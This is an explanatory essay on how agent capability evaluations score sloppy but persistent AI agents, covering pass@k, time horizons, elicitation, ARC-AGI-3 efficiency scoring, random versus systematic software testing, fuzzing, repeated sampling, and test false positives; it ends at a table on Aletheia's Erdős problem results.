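# How capability evaluations misjudge sloppy but tireless AI agents

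## What capability evaluations score, and what they leave out

A capability evaluation is a test of what an AI system can do. AI companies run these tests on their own models, and government institutes and independent research groups run them too. The results help people decide whether to release a model, which safeguards it needs and what work a business can give it. Older evaluations mostly consisted of questions with known answers. Many newer ones test agents. An agent is a language model that works on a task over many steps, using tools such as a command line and seeing the result of each step before taking the next.

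Unlike a model answering a single question, an agent can recover from a mistake. If it types a wrong command, it gets an error message and can type another. Some agents make many mistakes and still reach the goal, because retrying is easy. Whether an evaluation measures such an agent's ability fairly depends on what the evaluators count as success and how long they let the agent run.

### The parts of an agent evaluation

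An agent evaluation has a task, a set of tools, a token budget, a stopping rule and a scorer. An example in the *Tutorial* for Inspect, an evaluation framework from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), has nearly all of these parts. The agent must find a hidden string of text on an isolated Linux machine, using a command line and Python. It may submit up to three answers, and the run stops after 30 messages. The scorer checks whether the submitted answer contains the right string.

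The example sets no token budget, though Inspect also lets an evaluator cap tokens, running time or money. Tokens are the word pieces that language models read and write. A token budget limits how many tokens the agent may read and write in one attempt, meaning a single run at the task from start to stop.

An evaluator chose the limit of 30 messages, which the task itself doesn't require. Some limit is sensible, because some agents would otherwise run forever. But a failed run shows only that the agent did not find the string within 30 messages, not that it cannot find it.

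### Four kinds of score

The simplest score is the final outcome of one attempt. SWE-bench Verified, a widely used programming benchmark, gives the agent a bug report from a real Python project. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* explains that a solution passes only if it fixes the failing tests without breaking the ones that already worked. The number of bad edits the agent tried doesn't affect the score.

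Evaluators can also grade quality. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, gives the example of a customer-service agent handling a refund. One check establishes whether the refund went through, and another language model grades the conversation against a rubric, a written list of criteria such as whether the agent showed empathy and explained the resolution clearly. Human reviewers can also grade the conversation, but they cost more.

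The refund agent can also earn credit for single steps or milestones. Anthropic recommends giving it a higher score if it identifies the problem and verifies the customer but fails to process the refund than if it fails immediately. A stricter evaluator would mark every step and report per-step accuracy, the share of an agent's steps that are correct. Wrong turns between milestones don't lower an agent's milestone score, but each one lowers its per-step accuracy. Anthropic warns against checking for a fixed sequence of tool calls, because agents regularly find valid routes that the test's designers did not foresee.

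Finally, there is efficiency. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of puzzle games that come with no instructions, so a player has to work out the rules and the goal by acting. According to *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the paper that introduced the benchmark, the score for a completed level is

(human actions ÷ agent actions)²

with a cap for agents that beat the human baseline. If a person needs 10 actions and the agent needs 100, the agent earns (10/100)², or 1%. The squaring is deliberate. Without it, an agent that took twice as many actions as a person would still get half marks, and the benchmark's designers thought this too generous. The cost falls on exploration in particular: *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) notes that unguided exploratory actions lower the score quadratically. To save money, the evaluators also stop an agent once it has used five times the human number of actions on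 a level. An agent that solved every level of every game just inside that limit would score about 4%.

The benchmark is meant to measure how efficiently an agent learns, and this is a reasonable way to do it. The 4% is not the share of games the agent can solve.

### Verifiers and repeated attempts

A verifier is whatever distinguishes right results from wrong ones, such as a test suite, a proof checker or a human reviewer. Every scorer relies on a verifier, and verifiers make errors. Claude Opus 4.5 at first scored 42% on CORE-Bench, a benchmark on reproducing the results of scientific papers. Anthropic traced part of the low score to a grader that rejected "96.12" because it did not match "96.124991…". With the grading fixed and a less restrictive setup, the same model scored 95%.

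Where a good verifier exists, someone can run an agent many times and keep the attempt that worked. Evaluators express this as pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts at a task succeeds. Suppose each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others. One attempt fails with probability 1 − p, and all k of them fail with probability (1 − p)^k. So

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

If an agent succeeds in 5% of its attempts, the chance that 50 attempts in a row all fail is 0.95^50, or about 8%, so the chance that at least one succeeds is about 92%. An evaluator who allows only one attempt would correctly report a 5% success rate for the same agent.

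The formula assumes that attempts are independent, so it holds for a single task with a known p but usually gives too high a figure when p is a benchmark average. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* breaks down the results of GPT-5, an OpenAI model from 2025, on tasks that take a human expert between 90 minutes and three hours. (METR is a research group that tests AI agents.) GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third of these tasks, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Extra attempts help only with the mixed ones. In the extreme case, an agent might average 5% because it always solves one task in twenty and never solves the others, and 50 attempts per task would leave that average unchanged. Researchers have therefore had to measure how fast coverage (the average of pass@k over a set of tasks) grows with more samples.

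### Elicitation and the elicitation gap

Elicitation is the effort an evaluator makes to bring out what a model can do, through tools, prompts, budget and retries. AISI's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* cites research in which these techniques improved performance about as much as training with five to twenty times the computing power. The elicitation gap is the difference between what an evaluation measured and what the same model achieves with better elicitation.

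On ARC-AGI-3, the same model's score can vary widely with the setup. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports results for GPT-5.6 Sol with settings that retained its earlier reasoning from move to move and compacted the record as it grew. In one game, no frontier model on the official leaderboard had got past the first level, but GPT-5.6 Sol solved all six with the two settings on. A later model, GPT-6 Astra, scored 62.7% with the benchmark's standard setup and 99.9% with a "provider adapter", as EconoTimes reported in *GPT-6 Astra Scores 62.7% and 99.9%* (2026). ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives a cost of $26,000 for the run with the standard setup.

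The highest score is not always the right one. The designers of ARC-AGI-3 had researchers build special harnesses for its games, a harness being the software that connects a model to its task and tools. With one of these, Claude Opus 4.6 went from 0.0% to 97.1% in one game, but in another it scored 0.0% with or without the harness. The harness seems to have helped in the first game by supplying its builders' knowledge of that kind of puzzle. Retaining a model's reasoning between moves, by contrast, would help with almost any long task. NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), a guide from an international network of government-backed evaluators, warns that poor elicitation underestimates a model and that elicitation can also overfit the test.

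In an early set of guidelines, METR (2024) sorted failures by whether evaluators should fix them. A failure is "spurious", and should be fixed, if a run stops early because someone set the wrong token limit. Reasoning wrongly about a tricky technical concept is a real failure, which evaluators should leave in place. METR also described trade-offs, for example when an agent checks each step so carefully that it runs out of tokens before it finishes. A sloppier agent might have completed the task. METR called these categories informed guesses and had not tested them by experiment.

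The European Union's code of practice for AI developers, as summarised in Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), now requires signatories to use elicitation methods that minimise underestimates of a model's capabilities. The code's examples include adapting test-time compute, the computing power a model uses while it works on a task.

### Time horizon

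The time horizon condenses many outcome scores into one number. It is the length of task, measured in skilled human working time, that a model completes with a stated probability, usually 50% or 80%. METR times human professionals on its tasks and runs the agent six times on each. It then fits a curve of the agent's success rate against the human time and finds where the curve crosses the stated probability. A two-hour horizon refers to the human's working time, not the agent's, and agents are typically several times faster than people on tasks they complete.

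METR considers its time-horizon estimates above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks. Horizons also vary by type of work, and METR (2026) put them 40 to 100 times lower for visual computer use than for software.

The time horizon is one of the measures that penalize a sloppy but persistent agent least. It counts only whether an attempt ended in success, so an agent loses nothing by making mistakes and recovering from them. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, which introduced the measure, attributes the growth in time horizons primarily to greater reliability and a better ability to adapt to mistakes, along with better reasoning and other skills. But each run has a token limit and a time limit. METR checks whether the model had enough tokens, but other evaluators who use the method may not.

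### Three ways to underrate a persistent agent

The claim at issue is that an agent that performs steps poorly but can easily retry them can score low and still achieve the goal. This combines three complaints about evaluations: they score quality, they score individual steps, and they stop too early. Evidence for one complaint does little to support the others.

Rubrics penalize clumsy work, which underrates the agent if the user needs only the result, but users often need more than that. METR found that agents did substantially worse when it scored their work holistically than when it relied on automatic checks. The holistic scores may be unfair to work that functions, or the automatic checks may have missed real defects. Only someone who has to use the work can tell which.

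The complaint about steps has more direct support. Roig (2025), in *How Do LLMs Fail In Agentic Scenarios?*, read 900 records of three models working with files, spreadsheets and databases, and concluded that recovering from errors predicted success better than getting things right at the start. One of the models, Llama 4 Maverick, sometimes guessed the names of database tables, got an error, looked up the real names and carried on. It succeeded in 28 of 30 runs on a task with one database question.

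With six questions it managed only 13 of 30, mainly because it had guessed the values to filter by. A wrong filter value produces a wrong number without the error message that a wrong table name would trigger. So persistence helped where the mistakes were visible. Roig's conclusion also warrants some caution because it rests on one person's reading of three models, and the best of them, DeepSeek V3.1, recovered more often and guessed less often.

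Efficiency scores such as the one in ARC-AGI-3 belong with this complaint, because every wasted step lowers them.

Stopping too early is the easiest of the three to test, because evaluators can rerun the same model with a larger token budget and see whether it solves more tasks. AISI's *More compute, more capability* recommends reporting a capability curve, which plots success against token budget, instead of a single score. If the curve is still rising where the evaluation ends, the reported score is only a lower bound. The extra tokens can go into one long attempt, in which the agent finds and fixes its mistakes, or into several short ones. AISI expects the largest gains where an agent can check its own work, as in programming, and little gain where feedback is weak or absent.

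### The case for penalising brute force

Some researchers disagree that persistence deserves more credit. In *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation*, El Filali and Bedar (2026) write that evaluators "must penalize agents that brute-force solutions via infinite loops", even when those agents reach the correct result.

Their reasoning is partly about waste. They consider an agent that solves a task in 3 minutes with 500 tokens better than one that takes 30 minutes and 50,000 tokens. It is hard to disagree, since the user pays for every token and waits for every step. Performance also often rises with the computing power an agent uses, so a score that ignores computing power favors the agents that use the most.

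El Filali and Bedar care at least as much about predictability. People trust an aircraft because it flies repeatedly and within tolerances, and El Filali and Bedar want the same from agents, with failures that are rare and bounded. In their example, an agent that rebooks flights succeeds 70% of the time. It has about a 97% chance of succeeding at least once in three attempts, but a 34% chance of handling three requests in a row without a failure. The second figure is the one that matters to an airline, because each request comes from a different customer and a success for one doesn't make up for a failure for another.

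This argument is strong for agents that act for customers without supervision. It is much weaker where a verifier can discard failures before they do any harm. El Filali and Bedar concede this by accepting pass@k for writing code, where a person can choose the best of several results. They also advise grading what the agent produced rather than the exact path it took. The remaining dispute is mostly about who bears the consequences of failed attempts. Someone estimating what a determined attacker could do with a model has little reason to lower its score for wasted attempts if the attacker can tolerate them.

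El Filali and Bedar propose plotting the score against the money spent, as the ARC-AGI-3 leaderboard does. This keeps success and expense separate. Penalizing extra actions within the score combines success and efficiency in one number, so an agent that solves fewer levels can score higher. In a five-level ARC-AGI-3 game, the first level carries one fifteenth of the weight. An agent that solved only that level, with as many actions as a person, would score 6.7%, more than the 4% for an agent that solved all five levels with five times as many actions as a person.

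## Random against systematic software testing

Software testers had to choose between careful and careless methods long before anyone tested language models. A program has far more possible inputs than anyone can try. A tester can run it on random inputs, which takes almost no thought but repeats a lot of work. Systematic testing, where the tester analyzes the program first and chooses each input for a reason, wastes fewer tests but makes each one slower. Random testing has done better than one might expect. In 1984, Duran and Ntafos found that the two methods caught similar numbers of errors. When Hamlet and Taylor repeated the experiments in 1990 with different settings, systematic testing did only slightly better.

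*On the Efficiency of Automated Testing* (Böhme and Paul, 2014) accounts for the time each test takes and works out how slow systematic testing can be before random testing beats it. *A Probabilistic Analysis of the Efficiency of Automated Software Testing* (Böhme and Paul, 2015) extends the analysis.

### The model

A random test takes one unit of time, which covers generating the input, running the program and checking the result. A systematic test takes c units because it also includes the analysis.

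Böhme and Paul divide a program's possible inputs into k groups. Within a group, either every input triggers the same error or none does, so one test is enough to check the whole group. The random tester picks inputs uniformly at random and may test the same group many times. The systematic tester tests each group exactly once, in random order, and finishes after ck units of time, where c is the time per test. Böhme and Paul deliberately made the systematic tester stronger than any real tool, since it would need the group boundaries in advance.

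They consider two goals, reaching a given "confidence" in the least time and finding as many errors as possible in a fixed time. A confidence of 90% means that the groups tested so far contain 90% of the program's inputs. If none of those tests revealed an error, the program works on at least 90% of its inputs.

### Why there is a break-even cost

Suppose there are 100 groups of equal size and c is 2. The systematic tester covers a new group every two units of time, so it has covered 40% of the inputs after 80 units and 80% after 160.

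The random tester's first test always hits a new group. Once it has covered half the groups, about half its tests are repeats and its pace has dropped to that of the systematic tester, but it is already ahead. After 80 units it has covered 55% of the inputs, and the systematic tester catches up only at about 160 units, when both have covered 80%. Random testing is therefore faster for targets below 80% and slower for higher ones.

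If c were 3 instead of 2, the systematic tester would catch up later, at about 94%. For any target below 100%, the two methods tie at some value of c. If systematic tests are slower than that, random testing reaches the target first on average.

The tie is easy to calculate for groups of equal size. After n units of time, the two testers have on average covered these shares of the inputs:

random: 1 − (1 − 1/k)^n

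systematic: n ÷ (ck)

The systematic tester reaches a target x at time n = xkc. Putting this time into the random tester's formula and setting the result equal to x gives, for large k,

c = −ln(1 − x) ÷ x

For a target of 90%, c is about 2.6.

In real programs the groups differ in size. The random tester may take very long to hit a small group, while the systematic tester needs one test for any group. Böhme and Paul therefore looked for the group sizes that suit random testing least, and derived an upper bound on c for all programs:

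c = 1 ÷ (e · x · (1 − x)), where e ≈ 2.718

At 90%, this factor is 4.1. So if a random test takes 10 milliseconds, the systematic tester is less efficient on average once it needs more than 41 milliseconds per test.

| Target confidence | Break-even c, equal groups | Upper bound on c, any program |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 2.0 | 2.3 |
| 90% | 2.6 | 4.1 |
| 99% | 4.7 | 37 |
| 99.99% | 9.2 | about 3,700 |

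The bound overstates how slow systematic testing can be and still beat random testing. Böhme and Paul simulated four distributions of group sizes, and for a target of 99% the break-even point was never above 7, against a bound of 37. Real systematic tools should have a lower break-even point than the ideal one, because they test some groups twice, miss others, and often slow down as the easy parts of the program run out. However, the bound assumes that the ideal tester takes the groups in random order, so it does not cover a tool that finds the largest groups first, which would gain confidence faster.

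### Finding the most errors in a fixed time

The result is similar when the goal is to find errors. Suppose there are 1,000 equal groups, 15 of which contain errors, and c = 2. After 800 units of time, the random tester has found about eight errors and the systematic tester has found six. After 1,600 units, each has found 12.

Here the bound depends on the time available, n, and on q, the share of all inputs that lie in the smallest group with an error. Random testing finds more errors on average once c exceeds

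(n ÷ k) ÷ (1 − (1 − q)^n)

Böhme and Paul apply the same formula to a tester who has an hour to exercise as many paths through a program as possible. In their example, the program has a million paths, one random input in 100 million follows the rarest of them, and a random test takes 10 milliseconds. A systematic tool that exercises a new path with every test is worth choosing only if it needs less than about a second per test. Since that is 100 times as long as a random test, the systematic tool can be much slower per test and still be the better choice.

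Random testing is even more limited when errors are concentrated in rare inputs. In one simulation by Böhme and Paul, a few huge groups held most of the inputs, while the great majority of groups were tiny and more likely to contain errors. After 10,000 tests, the random tester had found fewer than three of the 20 errors. A systematic tester could have taken up to 100 times as long per test and still found as many in the same time.

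### Starting at random and then switching

Random testing makes discoveries fastest at the start, while systematic testing makes them at a steady rate, so it makes sense to start with random tests and switch to systematic ones later. Böhme and Paul's hybrid records how long each new discovery takes during random testing and fits a curve to these times to predict the next one. When the predicted wait exceeds c, the time a systematic test takes, the hybrid switches to systematic testing.

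With 1,000 equal groups and c = 5, the switch from random to systematic testing comes after 800 groups. In the model, random testing takes about 1,600 units of time to find those 800, and systematic testing takes another 1,000 to find the remaining 200, for a total of about 2,600. Systematic testing alone would take 5,000 units, and random testing alone about 7,500.

Böhme and Paul prove that the hybrid is on average at least as fast as either method if c is known and constant and switching takes no time. In their simulations, the hybrid did about as well as the better method, or better than both.

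### New bugs cost exponentially more

Böhme and Paul compare two methods on a given budget, but they do not say how much random testing would find on a larger one. Experience with fuzzing is a better guide to that. A fuzzer is a program that feeds software huge numbers of partly random inputs to find any that crash it. Google has fuzzed its own software and many open-source projects on more than 25,000 machines since 2016. By 2020 it had found about 16,000 bugs in its Chrome browser and 11,000 in other projects this way.

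Böhme and Falk (2020), in *Fuzzing*, studied how adding machines affects bug discovery by running two popular fuzzers on almost 300 open-source programs, using more than four years of processor time. Twice as many machines find the same bugs in half the time. But to find more bugs in the same time, a tester has to multiply the number of machines by a roughly constant factor for each additional bug. If that factor is two, as in their example, finding ten additional bugs takes 2^10, or 1,024, times as many machines.

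Böhme and Falk simulated the effect of adding machines rather than running thousands of them. They recorded when each discovery happened in an ordinary run and divided the times by two, four, eight and so on, as if more machines simply made the fuzzer faster. This nearly guarantees the result for old bugs. The result for new bugs is a real finding, because it depends on how quickly discoveries slowed in the recorded runs. If anything, it is optimistic, since real machines lose time coordinating with each other.

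Their explanation is that some bugs are far more likely than others to turn up in a single random input. As long as a bug's probability is small, doubling the number of inputs nearly doubles the chance of finding it. If each bug is half as likely to turn up as the one before it, testers can expect to find about one more bug each time they double the inputs. The law fails if only one bug is left or if all the bugs are equally rare.

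It also fits some programs better than others. For Wireshark, which analyzes network traffic, 64 machines covered no more of the code in 45 minutes than eight did. For libxml2, a library that reads XML files, coverage suddenly began to rise faster than expected. Böhme and Falk continued those runs for three months and found two phases of steady growth, so coverage that has been rising slowly can evidently speed up again.

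When Böhme and Falk asked practitioners on Twitter about the results, several replied that better fuzzers were needed. Cornelius Aschermann argued that better ways of altering inputs and better feedback can reduce the computation required by orders of magnitude. Böhme and Falk agree. They also recommend comparing fuzzers by the time they take to find the same bugs, because even a small lead in coverage can represent a huge difference in computation. This advice also matters for AI evaluations, because language models often show similar log-linear returns when sampled repeatedly.

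### A proof of 200 terabytes

The random tester in Böhme and Paul's model can never guarantee that it has covered every group. Some problems require that guarantee. A famous example involves Pythagorean triples, which are sets of three whole numbers with a² + b² = c², such as 3, 4 and 5. The problem is whether one can divide all the positive whole numbers into two sets so that neither contains such a triple. The mathematician Ronald Graham offered $100 for the answer.

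Heule, Kullmann and Marek (2016), in *Solving and Verifying the boolean Pythagorean Triples problem via Cube-and-Conquer*, proved by computer that the positive whole numbers cannot be split into two sets so that neither contains a Pythagorean triple (three numbers with a² + b² = c²). Such a split exists for the numbers up to 7,824 but not for those up to 7,825.

There are 2^7825 ways to divide those numbers, far too many to try one by one. Heule and colleagues used SAT solvers, programs that decide whether a set of logical conditions has a solution. A solver assigns a few numbers to sets and follows the consequences. If 3 and 4 are in the same set, for example, 5 must go in the other. When the consequences contradict each other, the solver can discard every division that includes those choices. Heule and colleagues split the problem into a million parts and solved them on 800 processor cores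 in about two days. The resulting proof takes up almost 200 terabytes.

This was brute force, but it was done carefully. The solver had to rule out every case, and the time this took depended heavily on the order in which it split the problem. Heule and colleagues estimated that the computation would take 300,000 processor hours with the standard settings. They reduced this to 35,000 by tuning the settings by hand.

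The other half of the result was much easier. One example is enough to show that a division exists for the numbers up to 7,824, and a computer can check it in a second. *The Science of Brute Force* reports that local search, which starts with a complete division and keeps altering it, finds an example in about a minute of processor time. Local search can't show that no example exists, so quick and careless attempts can settle the question only if the answer is yes.

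*The Science of Brute Force* (Heule and Kullmann, 2017) is partly a reply to the many people who doubted whether a proof that nobody can read means anything. The main objection is that such a proof adds nothing to our understanding. Heule and Kullmann answer that knowing whether a statement is true can matter more than understanding why, especially where safety is at stake. Engineers use the kind of solver that produces these proofs to verify hardware and railway systems. Heule and Kullmann add that some true statements may have no short proof, so anyone who insists on an elegant one may never learn that they are true.

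Another worry is that a huge proof may contain errors. Heule and colleagues have a very strong answer, because a fairly simple program can check the proof. *Efficient Certified Resolution Proof Checking* (2016) reports that a formally verified checker confirmed all million parts. Errors could still remain in the translation of the problem into logic, which Heule and colleagues did with 19 lines of code.

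*A new proof of two-color partition regularity of Pythagorean triples* (Leng, 2026) presents a much shorter proof for the two-set problem. ChatGPT 6.0 Astra found it after failing for ten hours to settle the general question, which allows any number of sets. The proof labels the numbers in one set +1 and those in the other −1. If neither set contains a whole triple, the three pairwise products of the labels in any triple add up to −1. The proof averages this sum over a carefully chosen family of triples and shows that the average cannot be negative, which is a contradiction.

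The critics were right that there was more to understand, but the 2016 answer was correct, and nobody had a better proof for ten years. Leng's proof also does not give the number 7,825. Heule and Kullmann had predicted that a short proof of the exact number was unlikely, even if someone found one for the general statement.

### What carries over to language-model agents

Böhme and Paul assume that a failed test wastes a little time but does no other harm. The same is true of a failed attempt at many agent tasks, at least when the agent works in a sandbox, an isolated environment for running code.

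They also assume a reliable signal of success, though they acknowledge that no practical method can recognize the correct output for every input. Fuzzers look for crashes, and Heule and colleagues had a proof checker. An agent has a comparable signal when it writes code against a good test suite, but not when it writes a market analysis.

The signal also has to be quick to obtain. Suppose a random test takes 10 milliseconds and a systematic one takes 100, so c is 10 and random testing easily wins at a target of 90%. If a person then has to spend a minute checking each result, both kinds of test take about a minute, c falls to almost 1, and systematic testing wins. A sloppy agent likewise loses its advantage if a human reviewer has to read every attempt.

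Agents depart furthest from the assumption that every test is an independent draw from the same fixed set of inputs. An agent can react to error messages, so its tenth try may be much better than its first. It may also keep using a wrong approach and make almost the same mistake ten times. The random tester has some chance of hitting each group, whereas a model may have practically no chance of producing what a task requires. That may be true of the tasks that GPT-5 always failed in METR's tests, although six runs per task are too few to distinguish a small chance from none. These differences make the figure of 4.1 unsuitable for comparing two agents.

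Fuzzers that use feedback are a closer comparison to agents. Both fuzzers in Böhme and Falk's study keep the inputs that reach new code and build later inputs from them, yet finding new bugs still took exponentially more computing power. In a preliminary experiment, Böhme and Falk also ran 32 such fuzzers in parallel. The fuzzers covered far more code when they shared their discoveries. Without sharing, they did not do much better than 32 fuzzers that used no feedback. Separate attempts by an agent usually share nothing either, so each has to rediscover what the others found.

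## Repeated sampling: many attempts by a weak model

Making many independent attempts is the crudest form of persistence, but it can let a weak model solve many more problems. In *Large Language Monkeys*, Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) gave models each problem up to 10,000 times and counted how many problems they solved at least once. The answers varied between attempts because a language model chooses each word partly at random.

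Brown and colleagues used five sets of tasks. Two consist of mathematical word problems, one at school level (GSM8K) and one at competition level (MATH). In the third, the model writes proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. CodeContests has problems from programming competitions, and SWE-bench Lite has 300 bug reports from real software projects. Each attempt at a bug is a whole session in which the model searches and edits the code, so they stopped at 250 attempts per bug to save money.

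DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct fixed 15.9% of the bugs with one attempt each and 56% with 250. The single-attempt record at the time was 43%, held by a system that combined two stronger models. Gemma-2B, a very small model, solved 0.02% of CodeContests problems with one attempt each and 7.1% with 10,000. An evaluator who allowed it one attempt would have concluded that it could not solve these problems.

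Comparing 250 attempts with one is hardly fair, so comparing by price is more informative. Five attempts per bug with DeepSeek's model cost $10.80 for the whole benchmark and fixed 29.6% of the bugs. One attempt per bug with GPT-4o cost $39 and fixed 24.0%, and one with Claude 3.5 Sonnet cost $51 and fixed 26.7%. DeepSeek's model fixed only nine more bugs than Claude, but it cost about a fifth as much.

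With the same amount of computing power, Llama-3-8B solved more problems than the much larger Llama-3-70B on both sets of word problems and on the Lean proofs, but the larger model was almost always the better choice on CodeContests.

### How coverage grows

Brown and colleagues found that a simple curve describes most of their results:

coverage ≈ exp(a · k^b)

Here k is the number of attempts per problem, and a and b are negative numbers fitted to the data. With one attempt, coverage is exp(a). As k grows, k^b shrinks towards zero and coverage rises towards 100%. The value of b determines how quickly that happens.

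For example, a curve that passes through DeepSeek's 15.9% at one attempt and 56% at 250 has a ≈ −1.84 and b ≈ −0.21. It gives 27% for five attempts, close to the measured 29.6%. If the curve held beyond 250 attempts, 1,000 attempts would bring coverage to about 65%, a gain of nine percentage points for four times as many attempts. The fit is only approximate, and is worst for the Lean proofs.

The slow growth is a little surprising, because the chance that every attempt at a single problem fails shrinks exponentially. The share of a benchmark's problems solved grows more slowly because the problems differ enormously in difficulty, as Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues explain in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025). Suppose a model solves one problem in 50% of its attempts, another in 1% and a third in 0.01%. To have a 99% chance of solving each, it needs seven attempts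 at the first, about 460 at the second and about 46,000 at the third. Böhme and Falk had already given much the same explanation for why new software bugs take increasing effort to find.

Evaluators can also use this to forecast coverage. Schaeffer and colleagues estimate how single-attempt success rates vary across problems, then calculate the coverage that more attempts would reach. In their tests on artificial data, this method needed 100 to 10,000 times less computing power to forecast as accurately as extending the coverage curve directly.

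### What an average success rate hides

An average success rate of 5% can mean a 5% chance on every task or certain success on one task in twenty. Extra attempts help only in the first case. Running each task once can't distinguish the two, but running each task twice helps, because a model that always solves the same tasks gets the same result both times, while a model with a 5% chance on every task rarely repeats a success.

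Real benchmarks lie in between. *When More Sampling Hurts* (Bay and Yearick, 2026) analyzes the records that Brown and colleagues published. Llama-3-8B solved MATH problems in 27% of its attempts. Its coverage was 82.9% after 100 attempts and 98.44% after 10,000, when two of the 128 problems were still unsolved. If it had had a 27% chance on each problem, 15 attempts would have been enough for 99% coverage. Bay and Yearick prove that, for a given average success rate, any variation in difficulty lowers the coverage that repeated attempts achieve.

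They measure this variation as a correlation, ρ, between attempts at the same problem. It is 0 if all problems are equally hard for the model and 1 if the model always solves some problems and never solves the others. For Llama-3-8B on MATH it was 0.48. When an evaluator runs n attempts per problem, they reveal only as much about the model's average score as this many independent attempts:

n ÷ (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

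The effective number of independent attempts per problem stays below 1/ρ, however large n gets. For Llama-3-8B that limit is about two, so 10,000 attempts per problem estimate the average score about as precisely as two independent attempts per problem would. An evaluator who wants a more precise average should add problems rather than attempts.

Bay and Yearick call this the correlation ceiling. It limits how precisely an evaluator can estimate an average, not what persistence can achieve. They also compared five sessions of a small Llama model on the same 500 problems and found that the success rate on a given problem hardly changed between sessions. The hundredth fresh attempt at a problem is about as likely to succeed as the first. This may not be true of an agent that continues from its own earlier mistakes.

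The share of tasks that a model has no chance of solving limits its coverage. If that share is 30%, coverage can never exceed 70%. The Pythia family of small research models may be an example. None of the eight models solved a single CodeContests problem, even with 10,000 attempts at each. Brown and colleagues suspect that the models were trained on too little code.

In practice, evaluators can't prove that a model's chance of solving a problem is zero. A model that solves a problem once in 10,000 attempts on average still has a 37% chance of failing 10,000 times in a row.

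### Finding the right answer among thousands

Coverage counts a problem as solved if any attempt is correct, which is useful only to someone who can identify the correct attempt. Brown and colleagues used tests to check code and a proof checker to check Lean proofs. For the word problems they used the answer key, which someone solving a real problem would not have.

They therefore tried to choose an answer without the key, by taking the most common answer, taking the one rated highest by a reward model (a model trained to score answers), or combining the two methods. When they went from 100 to 10,000 attempts with Llama-3-8B on MATH, coverage rose from 82.9% to 98.44%, but the accuracy of the best method rose only from 40.50% to 41.41%.

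Bay and Yearick explain why voting stops improving accuracy as attempts increase. Suppose a model gives the right answer to a problem 20% of the time and one particular wrong answer 30% of the time. The right answer may win a vote over ten attempts by luck, but it almost certainly loses over 1,000. As the number of attempts grows, the vote settles on the model's most common answer for each problem, and its accuracy can't exceed the share of problems where that answer is right. They call this limit the modal ceiling.

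Voting is still better than a single attempt. Llama-3.2-1B was right in about 27% of its attempts at 500 MATH problems, and voting raised its accuracy to 45%. About half of that 45% came from problems where the model was usually wrong, but its wrong answers were so scattered that the right one got the most votes. The gains from voting had nearly stopped by 64 attempts, while coverage reached 88% at 256.

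A better verifier might recover some of the lost answers. Brown and colleagues read the reasoning behind 105 of Llama-3-8B's correct GSM8K answers and found it sound in more than 90% of cases, even for problems that the model rarely solved. So the correct answers mostly weren't lucky guesses, and a verifier could look for sound reasoning. I would be more cautious about assuming the same of Pythia-160M, whose coverage on MATH rose from 0.27% to 57% with repeated sampling.

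 The key contains only final answers, and a very small model with 10,000 tries can probably guess many of them.

The answer key was wrong for one GSM8K problem, about a father who bets on horse races. Llama-3-70B never produced the key's wrong answer in 10,000 attempts, so it got no credit for the problem. The weaker Llama-3-8B did produce that answer, and the scorer marked it correct.

### Tests that accept wrong programs

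Software tests can also pass faulty programs, and more attempts don't solve this problem. Suppose each attempt by a weak model has a 10% chance of producing a correct program and a 5% chance of producing a faulty one that passes the tests. If someone retries until a program passes, that program will be correct two times in three, however many attempts it takes. More attempts therefore won't let the weak model match a stronger one that is right 80% of the time on its first attempt.

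Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, looked for this effect in HumanEval and MBPP, two sets of short programming tasks. They accepted any program that passed the original tests and then graded it with a much more thorough set. One task was to return the positive numbers in a list. One faulty solution turned decimals into whole numbers, and the original tests missed this error because they contained only whole numbers.

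Weaker models produced more of these false positives. Several were so prone to them that no number of attempts would have matched a single attempt by GPT-4o.

Stroebl and colleagues also asked how many attempts are worth making if a faulty program does harm. They gave each correct program a value of 1 and each faulty program that passed the tests a penalty, and treated computing power as free. With a penalty of 4, the best number of attempts was five or fewer for all four models they plotted. With a high enough penalty, it was best not to use the model at all. Later attempts are riskier because the model solves the easy tasks in the first few, and programs that pass the tests for the remaining hard tasks are more likely to be wrong.

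These results came largely from a subset of tasks with poor tests, so better tests would let a weak model benefit from more attempts. False positives rose steeply with more attempts for Llama-3.1-70B but only gradually for the Code Llama models, and Stroebl and colleagues could not identify the reason. The Code Llama models could therefore make many more attempts before the harm outweighed the benefit, at least where a false positive did little damage.

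The finding casts some doubt on the 56% that DeepSeek's model achieved on SWE-bench Lite. Brown and colleagues used the same tests to choose fixes and to grade them, so any faulty fix that passed would have counted as a success. Stroebl and colleagues also note that people rarely have ready-made tests in practice. The 56% measures what the model could do for someone who already had the benchmark's tests.

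Tests can also reject correct programs. Brown and colleagues found that 35 of 122 CodeContests problems had supposedly correct reference solutions that failed the tests. A persistent model can usually try again after such a rejection, so these errors do less damage than accepting a wrong program, which ends the search.

### Seven hundred Erdős problems

In research mathematics, the verifier is often a small group of experts with little time. Thomas Bloom's website collects more than a thousand problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. In December 2025, Feng, Trinh and colleagues spent a week running Aletheia, a Google DeepMind agent, on the 700 that the site listed as open (*Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini*, 2026). Aletheia checks its own proofs in ordinary language, and they relied on these checks to reduce the number of proofs that people had to read.

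| Stage | Number |
|---|---|
| Problems tried | 700 |
| Solutions that Aletheia's verifier considered possibly correct | 212 |
| Solutions that mathematicians could mark as right or wrong | 200 |
| Technically correct solutions | 63 |
| Correct solutions to the intended problem | 13 |
| Seemingly new solutions, some of them partial | 5 |

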